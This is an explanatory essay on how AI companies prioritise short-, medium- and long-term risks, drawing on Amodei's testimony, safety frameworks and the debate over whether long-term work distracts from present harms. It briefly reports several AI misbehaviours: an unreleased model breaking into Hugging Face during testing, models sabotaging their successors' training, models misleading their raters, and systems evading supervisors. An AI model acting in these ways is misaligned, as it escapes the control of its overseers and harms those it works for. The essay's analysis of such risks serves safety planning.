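# How AI companies balance short-term, medium-term and long-term risks in research decisions

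## What short-term, medium-term and long-term AI risks are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which of its dangers to work on first. A safety team with six months available could work on a harm that users report today, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to distressed teenagers. Or it could study a failure that nobody has seen yet and that the researchers expect only in later models, such as a system that evades its human supervisors. The team cannot do both in those six months, and the two projects would also compete for the company's computers. Large companies do some of each. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026 and, ten days later, a tool to track and stop AI workloads. Deciding how much of each to do is hard, and people in the industry often discuss it by sorting the risks into short-term, medium-term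 and long-term.

Most of these research decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has a looser definition, "general-purpose systems capable of performing a wide range of tasks". That definition leaves out the comparison with other models, which matters for risk because a new frontier model may have a dangerous ability that no earlier model had.

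Capabilities research aims to make models more able, for instance at programming or mathematics. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm, whether someone misuses them or they behave harmfully without anyone intending it. A large part of safety research is alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety and capabilities research overlap, since a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully counts as alignment and also makes the model a better product.

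### Amodei's three categories

Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI into three "buckets".

He defined short-term risks as those present in current AI systems "or that imminently will be present". He listed privacy, copyright, bias and unfairness in a model's output, factual accuracy, and the potential to generate misinformation or propaganda. Harm to a user's mental health also fits the definition, though he didn't list it.

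Medium-term risks are those that people would face in two to three years. Anthropic expected AI systems to improve so much at science and engineering in that time that someone could misuse them "to cause large-scale destruction", above all in biology. Amodei also named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, and added that the same progress could shift the balance of power between nations. He spent most of the testimony on this category. His warning drew on six months of work with biosecurity experts, who examined whether AI could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, which a person cannot look up in a textbook. The systems of 2023 could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that systems two or three years later would supply all of them, unless developers added safeguards.

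In Amodei's scheme, long-term risks "relate to where AI is ultimately going". Most systems in 2023 were passive and only conversed with users. Amodei expected systems to become harder to control as they gained autonomy and the ability to act directly on the world. He included misuse of highly autonomous systems and catastrophic mistakes in this category, with existential risk, a threat to humanity as a whole, at the far end. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported that he had presented the same scheme at a business conference two weeks earlier. There he distinguished long-term risks by the models' agency, describing models that "don't just output text, but they can do things". He told the audience not to "freak out about" the existential scenario, because it was not going to happen tomorrow, and put the chance that things would go wrong at "maybe 10%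 or 20%".

Amodei told the senators that employment does not fit neatly into any one category and probably takes a different form in each period. He did not elaborate, but illustrators might lose commissions to image generators now, and the losses could be much broader later if AI can do most office work. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his later essay, discusses jobs under economic policy, apart from the dangers for which he wanted mandatory safety tests. The poor fit matters inside a company because a team responsible for "misuse" or "loss of control" has no obvious reason to study wages.

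The three definitions use different criteria. The first depends on whether a risk is already present, the second on a number of years, and the third on what the systems can do, without specifying a date.

### How the labels move with the calendar

Three years from July 2023 ended in July 2026, so a risk that Amodei placed in the medium term may now be a present one, and in cybersecurity it is. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the level of cyber ability the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

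In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as The Irish Times reported in *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). By the time he wrote his essay on policy, he considered the cyber risk already real, and thought that biological risk might soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. Even risks classed as long-term have begun to appear already. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how, during testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

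The decisions examined below run from 2019 to 2026, so a fixed list of "medium-term risks" would be wrong for most of them. Each horizon counts instead from the date of the decision under discussion:

- **Short-term risk** is harm from AI systems already in use or about to be.
- **Medium-term risk** is harm expected within about two to three years of the decision, chiefly large-scale misuse in biology or cybersecurity.
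- **Long-term risk** is harm from later, more autonomous systems, up to loss of human control and human extinction.

The medium term ends around the middle of 2026 for a decision made in July 2023, and in late 2029 for one made in November 2026. An AI-assisted break-in at a bank in the autumn of 2026 would have been roughly a medium-term risk for the first decision and is a short-term risk for the second. Measuring the horizons from the date of each decision also guards against hindsight, because what a company should have done depends on which risks seemed near when it made the decision.

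### Prunkl and Whittlestone's criticism

A fixed starting date does not cure everything that is wrong with the labels. Three years before the Senate hearing, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers in AI ethics used the words "near-term" and "long-term", and found that the words ran several different things together. Sometimes this happened inside a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, which is close to what Amodei would later do. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions:

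| Dimension | Near end | Far end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Relatively certain and well understood | Uncertain and speculative |
| Extremity | Effects at any scale | Effects that may be particularly large |

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree, but only the first two are about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone think certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons a researcher might have for choosing one problem over another.

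Prunkl and Whittlestone's clearest example of a risk that is near-term in its capabilities but long-term in its impacts is injustice from algorithms already in use. It requires no new technology, but it could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. Suppose a bank's software wrongly turns down mortgage applicants from one neighbourhood. A company that classes this as a short-term risk will probably measure this year's error rate and fix it. It is less likely to ask how twenty years of refused mortgages would affect the neighbourhood. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities, and placed most of their own work in this area.

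The confusion can also lead people to argue about the wrong question. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, and debating dates did not address either question.

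The same test can be applied to the biological weapons risk that Amodei described. In 2023, the risk came from models somewhat more capable than the existing ones, the evidence for it was partial, an attack would have caused harm quickly, and the scale of the harm would have been extreme. The label "medium-term" conveys little of this. Amodei cited two dimensions, "the mix of imminence and severity of threat", when he asked for such risks to have priority in testing.

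Prunkl and Whittlestone granted that the dimensions are not independent, since anyone who looks for the largest impacts usually has to accept more speculative questions. More precise terms also don't settle how long a horizon is. Prunkl and Whittlestone's example of the "medium term" was five to ten years, two or three times as long as Amodei's. Three rough categories are probably good enough for a company dividing up staff and computers, provided that people say what makes a given risk near or far.

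### The four decisions and who takes them

A company acts on these risks when it decides what to study, train, release and publish. Reducing risks on one timescale can make it harder to reduce those on another. Two projects may need the same people, computing power or weeks before a launch. A single decision may also lower a risk on one timescale while raising one on another, a conflict that a bigger budget does not resolve.

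Research leads normally choose which projects to pursue, within the staff and computing power that executives allot. The conflict here is mostly of the first kind, as with the six months in the opening example. It is milder than it looks because some methods address risks on more than one horizon. Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, trains a model to follow a set of explicit principles. Amodei said the company used it to reduce bias and factual errors, and also to make Claude less likely to answer dangerous questions about biology. He also suggested approaching long-term risks indirectly, through more imminent ones "that serve as practice for them". Other work takes much longer to become useful. Amodei said Anthropic designed its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, to help with long-term risks "someday".

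Work on all of these risks also competes with work on products. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a published list of safety goals, partly because work on them "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Executives decide whether to start, continue or pause the training of a frontier model. The larger companies now have safety frameworks for this decision, which are published rules on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, or levels of ability at which the rules call for more protection or a halt. If a model reaches the first, High, the company may not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the second, Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it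 plans a release.

Such safeguards can take a lot of computing power and delay training. In August 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin put the extra computing power at roughly 20%. A run that would have used 100 units then uses 120, so a company with only 100 has about 83 left for the training itself. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, and put its largest run on hold.

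Training also produces conflicts of the second kind. Amodei argued that the danger and the solution "are often coupled", because the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI. If so, a new model gives researchers a more realistic subject for work on long-term risk but also brings large-scale misuse closer.

When OpenAI decides what to release, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. It is less clear than it used to be who does the underlying assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the responsible team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

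At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic applies these rules only to catastrophic risks and addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, this divides risks by extremity rather than by time, so a model's bias and its usefulness to a bioterrorist can fall under different rules. Legislation now affects some of this too,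 and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* matches the company's practices to requirements in California and the European Union.

Release also happens in stages, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Bias and misinformation reach the public mainly through external deployment, but loss of control can start earlier. Anthropic considers sabotage by AI most relevant, in the near term, to systems that AI companies use heavily in-house, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors even if it is never released to the public.

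Holding a model back also limits what its developers can learn. Amodei told the senators that it was hard to understand fully what bad behaviour a system is capable of "without broadly deploying it to users". Wide release exposes today's users to harm, but developers also learn things from it that they may need for later models. Companies often compromise through staged release, making a model available in steps and watching for harm in between.

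Researchers usually propose a paper for publication, and managers or reviewers clear it. Researchers at Google DeepMind often have to convince several members of staff, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). A paper that shows how a safeguard fails lets other companies repair theirs, but attackers can read it too. Amodei made a small decision about what to disclose in his testimony when he gave the findings on biological weapons only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered the senators a private briefing on the rest.

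## The arguments for putting each time horizon first

Some people want AI companies to concentrate on the harm their products do today. Others would start with the misuse they expect in two or three years, or with a later loss of human control over AI. Nearly everyone in this debate thinks a company should work on more than one of these risks, but they disagree about which project should get the next researcher or free block of computing time when several could use them.

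### Harm that is happening now

The case for starting with short-term risk runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are harming people today, so nobody has to guess whether the harm will happen.
2. Investigators can find the victims and name them.
3. The company that built or released the system caused the harm, or a good part of it.
4. The company can check a fix by measuring the harm before and after.
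5. Therefore the company should repair this damage before it spends money on dangers that may never arise.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, is one of the best-known advocates of this view. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter addressed none of the existing harms. They pointed to workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs, artists whose work companies take for profit, and immigrants who face "digital border walls". They wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

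In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender add wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care to the list of harms. Part of their article relies on the claim that language models cannot reason. That claim is hard to maintain given what OpenAI's Astra can do in cybersecurity, but the harms they list don't depend on it.

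One argument for putting short-term risks first is that developers can test fixes for present harms, but can't yet run the same tests on safeguards against systems that don't exist. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, defended a public statement on extinction risk that they had helped to organise, but they also described present harms. One was a health system's software, which was supposed to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the software discriminated against them. A developer who knows this can replace the stand-in, run the software again on the same patients and see whether the gap has closed.

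The argument's weakest premise is about who caused the harm. Brauner and Chan also describe how the Dutch tax authority, relying on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. The harm is certain and the victims are identifiable, but a government office caused it, not a developer of frontier models. The total harm that AI does today is therefore a poor guide to what any one company owes. The argument applies fully where a company's own product did the damage, as when Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users.

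### Misuse within two or three years

Amodei's reason for giving priority to the medium term was that its risks are both imminent and severe. Written out in full, the argument needs a little more than that:

1. Within two to three years, AI models may give many more people the means to carry out an attack that kills on a large scale.
2. Such an attack would do far more damage than a biased or inaccurate chatbot does.
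3. Existing models already show early signs of the ability, so developers can test for it and build protections now.
4. The protections have to be in place before the ability arrives.
5. Therefore this risk should come before harms that are nearer but milder, and before dangers that may be worse but are too remote to work on directly.

To support the claim that the risks were imminent, Amodei told the senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the effectiveness of the algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these rates give about a six- to twentyfold increase each year, and a 32- to 400-fold increase over two years. These figures measure growth in what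 goes into training, so a model won't necessarily become 32 times better at helping someone grow a virus. But they do suggest that a company which protects only its current model will be unprepared for the more powerful models that soon follow.

Work on misuse also has some of the practical advantages of short-term work. Anthropic trained Claude to refuse dangerous questions about biology and built systems to identify users who tried to break its rules. Testers can check whether a model refuses a dangerous question, though they can't count the attacks that the refusals prevented.

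The forecast has held up fairly well in cybersecurity, as Astra shows, and less clearly in biology. A harder problem is that the next three years will usually contain something dangerous, no matter when a company sets its priorities. If it always puts that period first, it will have at most three years to prepare for every later danger.

### Loss of control and extinction

People who favour long-term work doubt that three years is enough:

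1. A loss of control over AI could kill everyone, or permanently end people's ability to decide their own future.
2. Nobody could repair the damage afterwards, or learn from the first failure and try again.
3. Few people work on the problem, so each additional researcher makes more difference than in a crowded field.
4. The technical solutions and the international rules may take many years to develop.
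5. Therefore companies should put this work first, while there is still time for it to succeed.

The philosopher Huw Price gives the clearest defence of the points about scale and irreversibility in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rocket's elastic seals, had advised against launching after a freezing night, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious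 accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. On this view, anyone who wants to dismiss the risk has to show that it is extremely unlikely, while those who want it taken seriously only have to cast doubt on that.

One objection is that anyone could then block any activity by claiming that it might end the world. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts the objection as reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities that AI researchers give, such as Amodei's "maybe 10% or 20%", are far from tiny.

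Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, don't trust such probabilities. Their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, points out that a survey of experts collects personal judgements, whereas the probability of heads comes from many tosses of a coin. They also object when some philosophers multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by all the generations who might otherwise live, because no concern about people alive today can compete with the result. Price had already answered the first objection. He argued that nobody had run large trials of shuttle launches in freezing weather either, and that a person who cannot avoid a decision has to work with rough expert judgements. He seems right, but the objection to multiplication is harder to answer, because multiplying a poor estimate by trillions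 of people makes it much more misleading.

Price's principle also supports only the inclusion of long-term risk in the research agenda. He wants a research community that covers both the short and the long term, and does not ask anyone to put the long term first. The case for doing that depends on the claims about neglect and lead time, and both are now dated. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, described the field as growing but "still very small". By 2025, according to Loi and colleagues, a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. That may still be too little, but more than a handful of people now work in the field.

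Brauner and Chan cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 expected AI to broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to 20 years. They thought even 20 years was a short time to build the global governance that such technology needs. The early end of Hinton's range is 2028, which a company making a decision in late 2026 would count as the medium term. If he was right about that date, the case for putting long-term risks first has become more urgent and harder to distinguish from the medium-term case.

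### Whether long-term work distracts from present harm

Critics of long-term work often say that it draws effort away from people whom AI is hurting now. In a 2023 interview quoted in Pringle's *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (2023), Gebru complained that blaming a super-powerful tool "takes the attention away from real harms". A Nature editorial the same year was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the passages that Price quotes, the editorial compares the talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and argues that it helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), a group of organisations that included the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla made the milder request that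 the US government's AI Safety Institute not let emerging concerns overshadow well-known harms.

This distraction argument has two forms, which need different evidence. One is that people who read about extinction will worry less about biased software, and politicians will respond to what people worry about. The other is that the staff, money and computing power companies devote to hypothetical dangers are not available for present ones. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Mark Riedl on the limits of attention and research funding, which make both forms plausible.

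**Evidence on public attention.** *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

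The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. They raised the rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines were also a distraction, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in the first or second study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
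| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (adjusted p below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted p = 0.22) |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 (adjusted p = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted p = 0.71) |
| How much impact they would have (1 to 10) | −0.42 (adjusted p = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted p = 0.67) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses at once, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The one result that supports the distraction argument, the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed that threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce the fall. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

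Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, so the experiments could have missed an effect that builds up over years of news coverage. More importantly for companies, the experiments test only the claim about public attention. A participant can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a research lead with one vacancy has to choose which kind to hire for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

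*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is a more formal philosophical analysis of the argument. In its reconstruction, the critics claim that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, the paper examines whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would in fact distract anyone.

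Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument, which holds that concern about existential risk draws attention away from present harms, is largely unsupported because most of its links are weak. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the concern and the rise in generative AI funding, which grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument's proponents would predict. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some real trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about present harms might spend effort removing biased and toxic text from training data, which could do nothing to reduce existential risk.

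Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her colleagues attacked. The analysis therefore isn't independent of the dispute, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong. Most of its evidence also concerns public debate and legislation. Its main example from companies is Google, whose chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. This is evidence that a company reacts to an embarrassing failure, but it doesn't show how many researchers the company assigns to such failures before anyone notices them.

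In 2018, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna described funding for work on current AI systems and on advanced AI as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", rather than shares of a fixed budget. She argued that donors who cared about advanced AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, would probably not have paid for work that applied only to current systems. She thought the two fields also drew different researchers, since someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms than superintelligence. She did think the fields competed for media attention, and would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence altogether.

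Her point about funding applies well to charitable donors but much less well to a company, where the same executives divide up one payroll and one stock of computers. Her point about people applies better to companies. A researcher who joined a company to study deception by advanced models may resign rather than move to content moderation, in which case cutting the long-term team does not enlarge the short-term one.

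Loi and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive. They argue that long-term risk suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten current profits. In their view, if AI stays controllable, the risk doesn't affect revenue, and if it doesn't, everyone will have worse problems than lost revenue. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2025, because in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run and accepted the cost of extra monitoring. It is plausible that long-term work inside companies takes resources from work on present harms, but neither the experiments nor the philosophical analysis really tests this claim.

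### Present problems as practice for later ones

Many researchers think a well-chosen project can serve several time horizons, contrary to the distraction argument's assumption that time spent on one is lost to the others. Amodei thought the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard for policymakers to address, so he recommended approaching them through nearer ones. Under the testing regime he proposed to the senators, the same examiners could check a new model for bias, help with weapons and early signs that it could escape control. Krakovna named interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) as shared problems. She wanted more people to study both in current systems while considering whether their solutions would work on more advanced ones.

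Brauner and Chan argue that the lessons might carry over because developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, which causes trouble at every level of ability. The hospital software did exactly what its designers had specified, which was not what they wanted. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would cause the same kind of problem, with much higher stakes.

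This justifies choosing the near-term project only if the lessons apply to more capable systems and the project doesn't bring the danger much closer. People have long argued about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback meets these two conditions.

After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. The developers have it write several answers to the same question, and people mark the ones they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. The language model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is necessary because people could never read and rate all those answers.

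**Christiano's defence.** Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017. His manager, Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people straight away instead of trying a simulated version first. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He never expected the simple version to solve alignment, because people have trouble judging the consequences of a model's actions, and a model might behave well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm. But he thought researchers would find it hard to make progress on those problems before trying the simple version. A researcher proposing an elaborate remedy will struggle to convince anyone while the simple one is untested.

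More ambitious proposals also reuse parts of training from human feedback. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, and developers still have to turn that person's judgements into a reward. Training from human feedback also gives researchers realistic failures to study, such as a model that learns to mislead the people who rate it. Christiano did not count every improvement to the method as alignment research, and wanted researchers to show which important failure each project addresses.

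A critic replied in the comments that Christiano had underestimated what the method did for the industry. The critic argued that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic put the effect at about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy to use and open to everyone, and that the public had not noticed how far language models had already come. He expected that OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same result by training the model on written examples of good conversations.

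The critic thought this last point was probably the crux of the disagreement. A later comment cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence, since Microsoft had apparently used the next-best training method and ended up with something "economically unviable". That evidence relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

The two then tried to estimate how much sooner the extra money would bring human-level AI. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so that $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that it would bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all might have meant a delay of one to four weeks. The critic answered that money attracted by ChatGPT goes more directly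 into building general AI than most investment does, and might speed things up three to five times as much per dollar, which would turn Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten. The critic also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more.

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, has effects of its own. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as much as to the good.

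The critic seems to have been right that human feedback made chatbots easier to sell. By one estimate ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, though its free and simple interface must account for part of that. The figures in weeks are guesses on both sides, and even the larger ones are small enough that an advance in alignment could outweigh them. It is less clear whether the practice was worth that much, because human feedback works best where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and the long-term worry is about systems whose work people can no longer judge. Christiano listed training for those cases among the research he most wanted to see next.

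### Present harms as part of the catastrophe

Other writers reject the division between horizons because they think a present harm can itself make a later catastrophe more likely, whether or not anyone learns from it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the concept of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. Such a factor may not threaten humanity directly, but it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear weapons or the development of something worse.

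Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI already works in this way, through its effects on power and on the security of information. If the United States and China each believe they are racing to develop AI, their governments may cooperate less on other dangers, spend more on autonomous weapons and tolerate less caution from developers. None of this requires a system more intelligent than people. The paper also describes how hard it is for governments to control the companies involved. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis with plausible causal paths, and don't estimate how much any of them adds to the risk.

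Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a catastrophe with no single cause. On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends human civilisation or permanently cripples it. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A local failure spreads through connected systems, grows as other systems build on the error or feed it back, and eventually pushes the whole system past a critical threshold. Climate change is similar, since individually negligible emissions add up to a significant total.

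Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch citizens so closely that people censor themselves. A society might manage any one of these problems, but together they leave it with little ability to absorb another shock.

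If this is right, a company choosing among short-term harms should give less weight to the number of complaints and more to whether a harm damages something people need to cope with other problems, such as reliable information. Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm has this potential, and leaves the question of how to find the critical thresholds to other work. Without those thresholds, the accumulative view is hard to use for setting priorities. No single company sees the total harm, and each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

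Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues suggest a similar chain of events, in which human rights violations can erode democracy, and weakened democracies then fail to coordinate and cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They suspect that researchers neglect it because it is harder to model, but grant that showing such a bias would take empirical research. They say they take short-, medium- and long-term risks seriously, but they reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (systems with human-like abilities in all areas) and calculations in which preventing extinction outweighs everything else. They write that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always puts its own concern first.

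Their alternative starts from people's rights and from specific places. For example, AlgorithmWatch examined chatbots' protections against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland and found that the protections did not properly recognise regional candidates. The criticism is strong against anyone who would give long-term risk absolute priority, but weaker against a company that assigns only some of its researchers to long-term risk, which is closer to what the large companies say they do.

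Sætra and Danaher keep the distinction between horizons but deny that anyone has to choose one. They point out that ordinary companies manage very different risks at the same time. A chemicals manufacturer with high carbon emissions has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business model may fail, and a competent board would not treat these as competing views. They propose placing AI risks on a matrix by likelihood and impact. As an illustration, they rate extinction through runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias as almost certain but lower in overall impact.

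A company can tolerate a risk, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that creates it. Transferring a risk has been described as attractive for corporations but much less so for society. The company's response should be proportionate to the risk and fit with its responses to other risks.

Sætra and Danaher stress that their placements in the matrix are hypothetical and that a proper assessment would need much more analysis. They also expect some critics to refuse the exercise, because deciding which risks to measure is already a political choice. Another problem is that the matrix ranks risks, while a research lead has to choose between projects. An enormous risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce may deserve fewer people this year than a moderate one with a promising fix.

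## Comparing risks across time horizons, with a worked example

Sætra and Danaher's matrix leaves out how much of a harm each project would remove. Multiplying that share by the likelihood and size of the harm gives a rough value for a year of a team's work:

**value = probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of the harm that the work removes**

Multiplying the first two factors gives the expected harm. If a harm of 1,000 units has a 10% chance of happening, the expected harm is 100 units, and a team that reduces it by 5% prevents 5 units of harm on average.

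Grantmakers use a longer version of this calculation to compare charitable causes. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher in Oxford, gave it formal definitions in late 2014. It has three factors:

- **Importance** is the good done for each percent of the problem that people solve.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem they solve for each percent by which resources grow.
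- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases those resources.

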